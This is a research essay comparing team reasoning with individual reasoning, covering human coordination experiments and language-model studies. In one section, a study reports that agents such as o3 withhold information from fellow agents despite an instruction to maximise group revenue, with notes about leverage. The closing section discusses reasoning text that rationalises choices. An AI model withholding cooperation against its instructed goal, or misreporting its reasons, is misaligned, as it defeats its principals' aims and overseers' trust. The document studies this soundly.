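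A team reasoner compares two rules for the players in the group mode. If the rule is to cooperate, both players cooperate with probability w², exactly one does with probability 2w(1 − w), and neither does with probability (1 − w)². The expected total is

6w² + 2w(1 − w) + 2(1 − w)² = 6w² − 2w + 2.

If the rule is to defect, everyone defects and the total is 2. So cooperating is the better rule only when 6w² exceeds 2w, which means w is above one third.

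Now suppose we replace the team reasoners with benefactors, who also want the highest total but choose as individuals. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. A benefactor expects a total of 6q + (1 − q) = 1 + 5q if she cooperates and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q if she defects, so she should cooperate when q is above one sixth. But q depends on what other benefactors do. If she expects them to cooperate, q equals w, and she cooperates whenever w is above one sixth. If she expects them to defect, q is zero and she defects. When w is above one sixth, either expectation comes true if every benefactor shares it, and she has no way of choosing between them.

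| Chance w that a player is group-minded | Team reasoner | Individual who values the total | Self-interested individual | Player who obeys the word "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Between 1/6 and 1/3 | Defects | Either, depending on what she expects of others like her | Defects | Cooperates |
| Above 1/3 | Cooperates | Either, depending on what she expects of others like her | Defects | Cooperates |

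In the middle row, the team reasoner surprisingly looks less cooperative than a benefactor might. Suppose w is one quarter and everyone in the group mode cooperates. Out of 16 pairs, on average one pair gets 6, six pairs get 1 and nine pairs get 2. That adds up to 30, while 16 pairs of defectors would get 32. A model that only plays the part of a loyal teammate will probably cooperate here and leave the group worse off.

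So the experimenter should look at where the choice switches as w rises, and whether the player has a single answer at each value of w.

The switching point alone can mislead. A benefactor who doesn't know what other benefactors do might assume that half of them cooperate. Then q is w/2, which exceeds one sixth exactly when w exceeds one third, so she switches at the same point as the team reasoner. The same happens in any symmetric two-player game of this kind with two options each, because the team reasoner's threshold is twice the benefactor's. In Hi-Lo, for example, the threshold is two thirds for the team reasoner and one third for the benefactor.

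To tell a benefactor from a team reasoner, the experimenter has to change what the player expects of other group-minded players. Suppose w is one quarter and the prompt adds that nine in ten such players have cooperated in the past. The benefactor now puts q at 0.225 and should cooperate. The team reasoner should still defect, because the news doesn't change the best rule. Discouraging news is harder to interpret, because a team reasoner might take it as a sign that the others aren't reasoning as members of the group, which would lower w.

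### What people choose

Colman and colleagues tested team reasoning in games played by 81 people, mostly students. Each game had exactly one Nash equilibrium, so it had a definite solution under standard theory, but another outcome paid both players more. Participants received real money based on one randomly chosen game.

The first experiment put the choices into short stories. In one, you and your best friend collect for charity. One option raises £5 for you and £6 for your friend, and another raises £6 for you and £4 for your friend. Three other options favoured altruism, equality or beating the other person. The payoffs from both players' choices were added together, so the £5/£6 option was best for the pair and the £6/£4 option was best for oneself. In this story, 59% chose the option best for the pair and 35% the one best for themselves. In a story about campaigning against genetically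 modified crops, the figures were 49% and 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. In stories about a prize draw and a game of online poker, only 23% and 22% chose the option best for the pair.

The stories affected what people chose, which fits Bacharach's view that people reason as a team when they see the situation as a problem for a team. But talk of charity may just make people more generous. The £5/£6 option adds more to the total whatever the other player does, so a generous player would choose it without any team reasoning.

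In Colman and colleagues' second experiment, the same people played five abstract games with no story and three options each, labelled C, D and E. The pair did best if both players chose C, but the only equilibrium was for both to choose E. C was the most popular choice in all five games, chosen by 53% to 86% of players, and its lead over E was statistically significant in three of them. In every game, more than three quarters of those who chose C expected the other player to choose it too, so they knowingly gave up an extra pound they could have had by choosing something else.

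Colman and colleagues conclude that these players were maximising a collective payoff by team reasoning. The choices show that the players weren't maximising their own money, but whether they also show how the players reasoned depends on the game. The largest majority, 86%, chose C in the game that separates the two modes of reasoning least well. In that game, the pair's total from C is £16, £15 or £14, depending on whether the other player picks C, D or E. The corresponding totals are £15, £14 and £10 for D, and £14, £10 and £12 for E. C brings the most whatever the other player picks, so a benefactor can choose it without predicting the other player's choice.

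Another of the five games gives better evidence. Choosing C brings the pair £18, £17 or £12, depending on whether the other player chooses C, D or E, while choosing E brings them £12, £15 or £16. A benefactor who expects the other player to choose E should therefore choose E too, but 56% of people chose C and only 5% chose E. The other 40% chose D, which pays the chooser most if the other player chooses C. The choices of C still fit benefactors who expected the other player to choose C, and most of the people who chose C did expect that.

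*Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) uses a game in which the obvious choice is not the best joint plan. Two players see the same six cards, five worth 10 points and one worth 9, and score only if they pick the very same card. The computer shuffles the cards separately for each player, so position can't help them match, and nothing else distinguishes one 10 from another. If both pick a 10, they have a one in five chance of matching and average 2 points each, whereas if both pick the 9, they always match and get 9 points each.

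This distinguishes a team reasoner from an individual who assumes the partner is equally likely to pick any card. That individual should pick a 10, because each card is equally likely to match and a 10 pays more. The unreliable-team game alone can't distinguish these two reasoners.

Changing the numbers also reveals players who simply prefer the unique card. With five 10s and a 1, picking the 1 guarantees each player only 1 point, so the pair does better on average by trying to match on a 10. With three 10s, two 9s and a 1, the best choice is a 9, which gives an even chance of 9 points. A player who always picks the highest number or the unique one will get some versions right and others wrong.

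In an online experiment with 632 students, Thom and colleagues tried to make half of the participants think as "we". These participants counted words such as "we" and "our" in a passage, while the others counted words such as "they". The experimenters also matched the "we" group with partners of the same nationality and political preference, called the other player "your partner", and told them that the pair would win or lose a bonus lottery together. None of this had a detectable effect on their choices. They made the choice that fits team reasoning in 4.8 out of ten games on average, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They didn't feel significantly closer to their partners either, so the experiment doesn't show how thinking as "we" would have affected their choices.

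Thom and colleagues measured closeness by asking people to choose among pairs of circles, representing themselves and their partner, that overlapped to different degrees. Across the whole sample, people who chose more overlap also tended to make more choices that fit team reasoning. The relationship was small, with a correlation of 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores.

A laboratory experiment with 220 people paired some participants with a friend they had brought along and others with a stranger, to create a real difference in closeness. Friends reported much more overlap, but on average they did not choose the team-reasoning card significantly more often. Closeness again correlated with team-reasoning choices among strangers, at 0.25, but not among friends. When Thom and colleagues sorted the players by their whole pattern of choices, 46% of strangers fell into the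 group that fits team reasoning, but only 21% of friends did. Most friends followed the pattern of picking the highest card.

Thom and colleagues suggest that friends relied on their knowledge of each other and tried to predict what their partner would do. If so, people who felt closer to their partners were more likely to reason as individuals. But players' beliefs about a friend's approach to the game did not match what the friend reported. The researchers also chose this way of sorting the players after seeing the results, so the contrast between friends and strangers needs a new test.

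### Predicting a less sophisticated player

Cognitive hierarchy theory, the main rival to team reasoning, explains coordination by levels of strategic thinking. A level-0 player doesn't think about the partner and, in the simplest version, chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes the partner is at level 0 and picks the best reply. A level-2 player assumes the partner is at level 1, and so on.

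In Hi-Lo, Hi is the best reply both to a partner who chooses at random and to one who plays Hi, so every player above level 0 chooses Hi. The endless regress in Ann's reasoning stops because the level-0 player chooses without reasoning. Every player above level 0 stays in the individual mode throughout.

The card game results are evidence against this simple version, which predicts that thinking players will always choose a 10. But level-0 players might choose whatever stands out, such as the only 9, and level-1 players would then pick the 9 to match them. Thom and colleagues grant that a version in which level-0 players are drawn partly to high payoffs and partly to unusual ones might reproduce the whole pattern they attribute to team reasoning, although nobody had yet shown this with a formal model. They think the theory doesn't explain why people who feel closer to a stranger follow that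 pattern more often. Their case for team reasoning therefore depends heavily on this correlation, which is modest.

In *Explaining focal points* (2010), Bardsley and colleagues compared the two theories by changing the instructions and keeping the options the same. Around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham chose from sets of options such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Sometimes they just picked an option, sometimes they guessed what another person had chosen, and sometimes they tried to match a partner who was also trying to match them.

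If coordination is only prediction, people who try to match each other's answers should score about the same as people who guess what others pick. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports human scores on the same questions it uses to test language models. Each score is the chance that two randomly chosen people give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choices score about 1. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating. In Nottingham, the scores were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18.

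In Amsterdam, people seem to have done something when coordinating that they didn't do when guessing, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham, people did nearly as well when guessing as when coordinating, so prediction could explain most of their success. Thom and colleagues describe the wider literature as similarly mixed, with some choices explained only by team reasoning and others only by levels of thinking, sometimes within one experiment.

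Another explanation based on individual reasoning is that people expect others to choose as they do, as psychologists have proposed. Someone who thinks "whatever I pick, my partner will pick" should choose Hi, since that makes Hi-Hi the likely result. Thom and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings, because telling people how similar their partners were made them see more similarity but didn't change their choices. But the explanation matters more for language models than for people, because the expectation is unusually well founded when a model plays against a copy of itself.

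The unreliable-team game can help here too. A benefactor who expects other benefactors to mirror her choice compares a total of 1 + 5w from cooperating with 2 from defecting, so she switches to cooperating when w is one fifth. Bacharach's team reasoner switches at one third. The prompt has to specify that the team settles its rule before anyone knows who will be in the group mode, as Bacharach's team does. A player who evaluates the rule after learning that she is in the group mode makes the same comparison as the mirroring benefactor and also switches at one fifth.

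### Can any pattern of choices settle it?

Duijf gives a reason to think that choices alone never can. After showing that fairness, fixed weights and reciprocity fail to select Hi, he constructs an individual motive that succeeds. People with this motive care about the group actions they take part in. The value of an outcome to such a player is

γ × (her own payoff) + δ × (the best result for the group that her action left possible),

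where γ and δ say how much she cares about each.

Suppose Ann cares only about the second part. Playing Hi leaves Hi-Hi possible, so it is worth 2 to her, even if Ben plays Lo and they both get nothing. If she plays Lo, the best possible outcome is Lo-Lo, so it is worth 1. She picks Hi without predicting Ben's choice or asking what "we" should do. If she also cares about her own payoff, Hi-Hi is still the only equilibrium as long as δ is larger than γ. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 to a lone defector and 0 to the other player, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when 2δ is larger than γ.

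For the general proof, suppose that everyone belongs to the team and that exactly one combination of actions is best for it. A player who does her part keeps that combination possible, while any other action rules it out and makes the best remaining result for the group worse. If each player cares only about the best group result her action leaves possible, each prefers to do her part whatever the others do, and the best combination is the only equilibrium. Standard individual decision theory, applied to players with this motive, therefore gives the same recommendations as team reasoning.

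The motive is strange because Ann is as satisfied when Ben lets her down as when they succeed, since either way she did something that could have been part of success. Duijf accepts that it is unorthodox, but notes that economists already allow people to care about how an outcome came about, for example whether someone acted kindly. He also leaves open whether the motive avoids collective reasoning, because the player has to know how the group ranks the possible combinations and may only be able to work that out by thinking as a member.

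The case of the unreliable team would distinguish a team reasoner from a player who cares only about what her action leaves possible. Cooperating leaves a total of 6 possible, while defecting leaves at most 2, so this player cooperates at every value of w. Bacharach's team reasoner defects when w is below one third. But a theorist can easily revise the player's motive to fit, by supposing that she values following whichever rule is best for an unreliable team. The same kind of revision works for any pattern of choices, since one can always imagine an individual who likes doing what team reasoning recommends.

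Successful coordination isn't reliable evidence of group reasoning either. Duijf (2017), in *Beyond team-directed reasoning*, argues that pro-group intentions guarantee successful cooperation in some situations where team reasoning does not.

None of this refutes Gold and Sugden's view that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that formed it. It does mean that the evidence has to include more than choices. Duijf draws the same conclusion, writing that defenders of team reasoning have to bring in mental states such as beliefs and motivations, and would need a reliable way to find out which mode of reasoning people use.

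The result matters less for the narrower question about language models. A model with Duijf's motive would still work out which combination of choices is best for the group and do its part, whatever we call that. It would differ from a model that reacts to the word "team" and from one that only predicts what its partner will do. A well-chosen set of games can separate these cases, because ordinary motives and verbal habits would lead to different choices in them.

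### Models that match without talking

Matching another model is much weaker evidence. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, with the same three instructions. They asked each model each question 90 times, using three random orders of the options. The table gives the average scores for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each family's scores pool the answers of several large models.

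| | Amsterdam: pick | Amsterdam: guess | Amsterdam: coordinate | Nottingham: pick | Nottingham: guess | Nottingham: coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The Llama models coordinated better than people in both Amsterdam and Nottingham. But most of the agreement among the Llama and Qwen models was already present when the prompt only told them to pick something and said that their earnings depended on their own decision alone, which gave them no reason to agree. An instruction to coordinate raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. It raised Llama's by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by about 0.15 in each city.

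One question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When people just picked, their choices varied and they scored 1.46. When they tried to coordinate, they converged on money and scored 4.33, close to the maximum of 5. The models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when coordinating, so trying to match did not help them.

Aharon and colleagues also found no clear improvement when they had OpenAI's GPT-oss models reason more before answering. The larger model often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose the first option in the list, although the experimenters had shuffled the lists. On a question about years, many models favoured 1979 because it was the only prime number, which works if one's partner is also looking for primes. The people in Nottingham mostly chose 2000 when picking or guessing.

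Telling the models to choose as a person from Amsterdam or Nottingham raised their scores a good deal. When Qwen chose as someone from Amsterdam, its score for coordinating rose from 1.92 to 2.80, but its score for picking rose more, from 1.77 to 2.98. The instruction therefore seems to have narrowed the models' favourites, whether or not they were trying to match anyone.

Shared training is a likely source of this agreement. Two copies of a model have the same parameters, and therefore the same leanings towards particular words, positions and numbers. Models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text, in which Saturday night is a more popular time than Monday morning. Models can therefore match without reasoning about each other. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family match more than a mixed group does, because their answers vary less, but they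 didn't vary the training data, so the shared-training explanation remains untested.

These questions also differ from Hi-Lo. In Aharon and colleagues' example, every option is worth 10 points, so no combination of actions is uniquely best and the simple form of team reasoning doesn't recommend one. The card game would be harder to pass through shared habits alone. Two copies of a model that tends to pick high numbers would each take a 10, but with five identical 10s shuffled separately for each copy, they would usually take different ones.

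## Does telling a model to act as a team change what it does?

Telling the models to match a partner raised their scores only slightly on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. In other games, instructions and hints about serving a group have had much larger effects. But only some of these experiments can distinguish group deliberation from obedience, a reaction to a friendly word, or a prediction of what the others will do.

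### An instruction to maximise the group's revenue

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed models to cooperate in a setting where they lose nothing by cooperating. Ten copies of one model, called agents, work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks to finish, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send pieces it holds, and submit any task for which it has all four.

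An agent gives up nothing by sending a piece, because it keeps the piece too and can take as many actions per turn as it likes. A finished task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it, so helping another agent neither raises nor lowers the helper's own revenue. The prompt tells every agent to maximise "the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate with the others to achieve this.

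The best policy is for agents to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit finished tasks at once. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. When Yadav and colleagues ran a program that follows this policy, it finished 204 tasks on average, which they treat as the optimum.

Eight models were each run five times. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 78.9% of the optimum, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 64.7%, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50.4%. OpenAI's o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, reached only 16.9%. Across the eight models, performance correlated only weakly with general capability (0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship, but o3's result shows that a capable model given a plain instruction to cooperate can still do very badly.

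A high score isn't evidence of group deliberation. As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, helping is best for the total whatever the others do, so a benefactor or a merely obedient model would help too. Every run included the instruction to cooperate, so the experiment can't show how much difference the instruction made.

### Withholding or overload?

To find out why some models did so badly, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In some runs the system requested every missing piece for the agents, which only had to reply and submit. In others it replied to every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. In separate runs, agents did everything themselves but earned a small bonus for sharing. The table shows the share of the optimum that each model reached.

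| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 79.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 61.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 67.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 33.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
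| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 7.0% |

O3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all exceeded 90% with automated replies but stayed below 20% with automated requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models can do the work but withhold information from one another, even though they gain nothing by it.

Withholding alone doesn't explain o3-mini's results well. In normal runs it answered 94.6% of requests and reached half of the optimum. If its agents were simply reluctant to share, extra requests should still have brought in at least as many pieces as before, but output fell by two thirds. The share of requests that o3-mini answered dropped to 76.5%, and the share of completable tasks that it submitted dropped further, from 95.4% to 60.7%. Withholding can't explain the drop in submissions, because an agent with a completable task already has all four pieces. If o3-mini had submitted every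 task it could, it would have reached about 28% of the optimum instead of 17%. The failure to submit probably reduced output by more than this, since an unsubmitted task also takes up one of the agent's two slots and keeps a new task from arriving.

Automating the requests raised the share that GPT-5-mini answered from 45.4% to 65.0%, but the number of tasks it finished fell from 79 to 38. Again, it submitted a smaller share of the tasks it could have completed, 70.5% instead of 95.1%.

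An agent with many requests to answer may lose track of its own tasks, which would explain this pattern. Judging by the number of messages per finished task, o3-mini's agents exchanged roughly 450 messages in a normal run and roughly 800 when the system made the requests. The high scores with automated replies fit this explanation as well as they fit withholding, because automating the replies removed both the chance to withhold and the work of answering.

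But overload can't be the full explanation either. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small and fast model, rose from 30.5% to 86.4% with automated requests, so the volume is manageable. And o3 answered only about 60% of requests with or without automation. Its written notes often mention leverage and bargaining, while o3-mini's almost never do. Withholding is therefore a plausible explanation for much of o3's shortfall and a weaker one for o3-mini's, although even o3 submitted fewer than half of the tasks it could have completed.

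The 94.6% figure may be too high because it counts unsolicited help as well as replies, and an appendix gives 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, o3-mini was already ignoring many requests before anyone automated them, but the drop in submissions would still need an explanation. Limiting the automated requests to the number that agents normally receive would help distinguish overload from withholding.

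The sharing bonus paid the sender $1,000 per piece, a tenth of the value of a task, and o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. The share of requests that o3 answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of completable tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%, although the bonus didn't pay for submissions. The increase in output looks like a sign of individual-mode reasoning, because the bonus gives a self-interested agent a reason to share, and an agent that cared about the system's revenue already had one. But the bonus seems to have had some other effect too, and it isn't clear what.

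For o3-mini, the bonus raised output by only 19.6%. Spelling out the best policy step by step in the prompt raised it by 25.3%. Hiding the other agents' revenues, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes raised it by 29.4%, perhaps because the agents were less tempted to compete or had less to read. GPT-5-mini's output nearly doubled when the prompt spelled out the policy, a larger gain than the 74.5% from the bonus. An agent that worked out its part from the group's goal wouldn't need those steps, so a model that does much better with them is responding more to instructions than to the goal.

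### Naming the goal and naming the partner

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, combined an instruction to serve the group with a claim about who the partner was. In their game, two players each receive 10 points in each of 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally, so each point contributed returns 0.8 to each player. Each gets 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes anything. But within a round, a player ends up 0.2 points better off for every point kept, whatever the other does.

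Long and Teplica had language models play games in pairs and varied the prompts. Some prompts began "Prioritize collective welfare", some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some set no goal. The prompt also described the partner either as another AI agent or as the model itself, so GPT-4o, for example, was told it was playing GPT-4o. The second description was false, because GPT-4o was actually playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was playing Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers ran 100 games for each combination of prompts, then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without asking for reasoning or reminding the models each round who the partner was.

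The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when the prompt named the model itself as the partner. It covers the games in which both players had the same kind of goal.

| Model | Collective goal: original | Collective goal: reworded | No goal: original | No goal: reworded | Selfish goal: original | Selfish goal: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
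| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

A player who wants to maximize the two players' combined payoff should contribute all 10 points whoever the partner is, because each point contributed raises the total by 0.6. GPT-4o and Qwen3 contribute over two points less when told their partner is a copy, so neither group reasoning nor pro-group individual reasoning can fully explain their choices. A simple reaction to the word "collective" can't explain the difference either, because the word appeared in both versions. Mirroring predicts the opposite result, because a player who expects her copy to match her would expect 16 points from contributing everything and 10 from contributing nothing.

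For every model except Llama 4, a gap of two to three points appeared in the first round, so retaliation isn't needed to explain the change. Long and Teplica suggest that models with a collective goal may have become wary of defection, but are unsure because the models rarely wrote about playing against themselves.

The large increase under the selfish goal may be due to a missing instruction. In the prompts that Long and Teplica print in full, the version that names the partner leaves out the instruction to maximise one's own payoff. If the models received those prompts, they may have contributed more just because they hadn't been told to be selfish. According to the main text, however, both versions included the instruction, so it is uncertain what the models read. The reworded prompts include it in both versions, and with them the increase shrank to about half a point or less, or became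 a decrease. This is only a hint that the missing instruction mattered, because the experimenters changed several other things at the same time.

Telling a model who its partners were had a different effect when four real copies played one another with a collective goal. Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told that the others were copies, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. Qwen3 contributed more for the first five rounds, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Telling a model about its partners can clearly affect its choices, but not in a consistent direction.

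The effect of the collective goal itself is harder to judge, because all the numerical comparisons are between different descriptions of the partner. In the reworded two-player games, GPT-4o's contributions held steady or rose under the collective goal, but they also did so when the prompt set no goal.

### Group words without a stated goal

A prompt can also suggest a group without telling the model what to aim for. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). Four agents each had $20 and could contribute to a pool that grew by 60% before they split it equally. Before the game, two agents read "we are family", "mine is also yours" and "caring for each other". The other two read "how are you useful for me", "I want to profit" and "making a deal". Over ten games, the agents that read the family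 phrases contributed about 65% of their money, and the others about 30%.

Every agent had read either the family sentences or the profit sentences, so the experiment doesn't show which set made the difference. In a separate experiment with the same stakes but neither set of sentences, agents whose contributions were private gave about 35%. This suggests that the family sentences raised contributions more than the profit sentences lowered them, though the comparison rests on only five games. The gap might also come partly from the agents' order or names, because the agents called Alice and Bob read the family sentences and contributed first, while Casey and David read the profit sentences and contributed last.

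None of the sentences sets a goal for the group, so obedience to a stated goal isn't a good explanation, although "mine is also yours" comes close to an order to share. Cooperation triggered by particular words remains a very good explanation. Each dollar contributed returns $1.60 to the group, so an agent would contribute whether it was reacting generously to the word "family" or calculating what is best for the family. If the pool shrank by 20% instead of growing, contributing would make the group poorer. An agent that reasoned about the group would then keep its money, while one that reacted to the word would still contribute.

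Sreedhar and colleagues also varied the game's name. Agents told it was the "Teamwork Game" contributed 75% of their money in the first of five rounds and 55% in the last. Agents told it was the "Taxation Game" went from 30% to 45%. Each group included two agents given each name, and all of them learned their payoffs after every round. The name's effect may have faded because the agents adjusted to what the others were doing, as an individual reasoner would. It could equally have faded because "Teamwork" players stopped believing they had teammates, or because a word near the start of the prompt mattered less as the record of the game grew.

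In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) got a larger shift without any kinship or teamwork language. They asked 82 models from 11 families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, to choose between options A and B in an imaginary vote by all of humanity. Anyone who chooses A survives, but anyone who chooses B survives only if at least half of the people choose B.

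One wording starts with the individual: "If you choose option A, you will survive." The other describes what happens to groups of voters, including "If more than 50% of people choose Option B, everyone will survive." The outcomes are the same, except that the second wording doesn't cover an exact tie. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual wording and 68.8% with the collective one. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100% and Meta's Llama models from 0% to 85%, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%.

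The switch to B may not mean that the model started thinking about the group, because everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, without anyone taking a risk. B is better for humanity only if some people are going to choose it anyway and need a majority to save them. A model that worked through the combinations could defend either answer, but its reasons would be the same under both wordings. So the choice can't depend only on who lives and who dies. The result is compatible with Bacharach's view that a description can lead a player to see a problem as "ours", but also with a model that picks whichever option appears next to the word "everyone".

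### How much can an unrelated rewording do?

If irrelevant changes in wording also shift contributions, a difference between a team prompt and a plain one may have little to do with teams. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) gives an idea of how large such shifts can be. In one of its games, four players each decide how much of a stock of 30 to contribute. They lose what they put in unless the total reaches 60, which is 15 each if they share equally. The prompt fills in a default contribution of 0, 15 or 30, which the model can change.

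The experimenters varied only the sentence that presents this number. One version reads "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." Another reads, for a value of 15, "A value of 15 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." Both leave the choice to the model. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each possible answer, rather than asking the same question many times. With the "pre-selected" sentence, filling in a number raised the probability that the model chose it by 0.41 on average. With the "shown by default" sentence, the increase was only 0.15.

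These averages cover seven models (GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B), some of them newer than those in the other experiments. The models differed widely. The full-size GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 hardly reacted to the pre-filled contribution under any wording. But the wording did affect GPT-5.4 in a second game, about how much to take from a shared resource. There it gave a pre-filled 26 a probability of 0.27 when the sentence called the number "pre-selected" and 0.88 when it said "pre-filled", though no standard analysis of that game recommends taking 26.

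Montero-Porras and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and asked for a single answer, so pre-filled numbers might have less effect on models that think before they answer. Because the study tested pre-filled numbers, it doesn't show how far a team prompt would move the same models. It does show that the models that followed the number didn't choose only by working out which combination of contributions was best. An experiment on team prompts therefore needs several wordings of each prompt. Otherwise the apparent effect of "team" might be no larger than that of replacing "pre-selected" with "shown by default".

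### When generosity doesn't help

In the contribution games, a model can help the group just by giving more. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a task in which no choice is more generous than another. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, don't see one another's numbers and don't know how large the group is. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

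Suppose the target is 500 and the sum is 510. If every agent lowers its number by 2, the sum drops to 490. If every agent then raises its number by 2, the sum returns to 510, and the group can repeat this forever. The group can hit the target if some agents move while others stay put or move by different amounts, but an agent can't work out which of these to do from the word "cooperate".

Riedl tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game. The second gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality traits. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do and how their actions might affect the group's result.

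The success rate didn't differ significantly among the three prompts, but the agents' behaviour did. Riedl measured how well the numbers chosen by any three agents, taken together, predict how far the whole group will miss in the next round. After corrections for chance and for trends over time, this measure was close to zero with the plain prompt or the personas alone, but clearly positive when the prompt also asked agents to consider the others. Stable differences between the agents in a group were also most common with that prompt. A further analysis found that the prompt might have improved performance indirectly, through closer coordination, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

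Word-triggered cooperation can't easily explain these changes, because the agents had no cooperative-sounding option to pick. Obedience doesn't fully explain them either, because the prompt told agents what to think about but not which numbers to choose. However, someone in the individual mode also asks what the others might do. An agent can forecast that the others will overreact to "too high", keep its own number steady, and so help the group without ever asking what "we" should do. A team reasoner would look for a rule that works if everybody follows it, such as changing one's number only one time in five. The measurements don't show which kind of reasoning the agents used. They also don't show whether the instruction would work without personas, because it always came with them.

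Riedl repeated the experiment with two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3. The smaller Llama model mostly failed to escape the back-and-forth. Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck in endless loops of reasoning. In some cases it was trying to work out what the other agents were thinking, which is the same regress Ann faced in Hi-Lo.

### "We" against "I"

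None of these experiments compares "we" with "I" while keeping the stated goal the same. The family sentences differ from the profit sentences in both their pronouns and the motives they suggest. "Prioritize collective welfare" changes the goal itself. Wang and Zhang changed which outcomes the prompt mentions, and neither of their versions contains the word "we". Riedl's instruction directs attention to other agents, but both modes of reasoning can involve such attention.

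To keep the goal fixed, a test could tell every model to aim for the highest total and vary only whether it asks "What should I do?" or "What should we do?" A change this small may not affect people's choices, since Thom and colleagues tried to make students think as "we" and found no detectable effect on what they chose. Models have reacted strongly to even smaller changes, so a difference between the two questions would be interesting only if it was larger than the difference between two wordings of the same question, and if the models' choices changed when the best combination did.

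The results for prompts about a group also come mostly from older models. Yadav and colleagues tested o3, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and others released by 2025, and the only result for the family sentences is from GPT-4o-mini. The study of pre-filled numbers included GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 but didn't tell them to act as a team. GPT-5.4 was steady in the contribution game, but that is a poor guide to how it would respond to such a prompt, because one sentence easily changed its behavior in the game about taking from a shared resource.

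## Does the "we" in a model's written reasoning produce its choice?

The experiments on team prompts mostly recorded what models chose, not whether their written reasoning led to those choices. A model on a team may write "we both gain most from Circle" and then pick Circle, but it might have picked Circle without writing that sentence.

### Cause, by-product or rationalisation

The sentence is a cause of the choice if changing it would have changed the choice.

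The sentence is a by-product if something else produced both it and the choice. For example, the word "team" in the prompt might make the model more likely to write "we" and, separately, more likely to pick Circle.

A sentence in a model's written reasoning is a rationalisation if it gives the wrong reason for the model's choice, as when a model picks Circle because Circle came first in the list but writes about mutual gain.

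Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two routes from the prompt to the answer. Information can pass through the written reasoning or bypass it. A model may use both routes at once, so a sentence in the reasoning can contribute to a choice without fully determining it.

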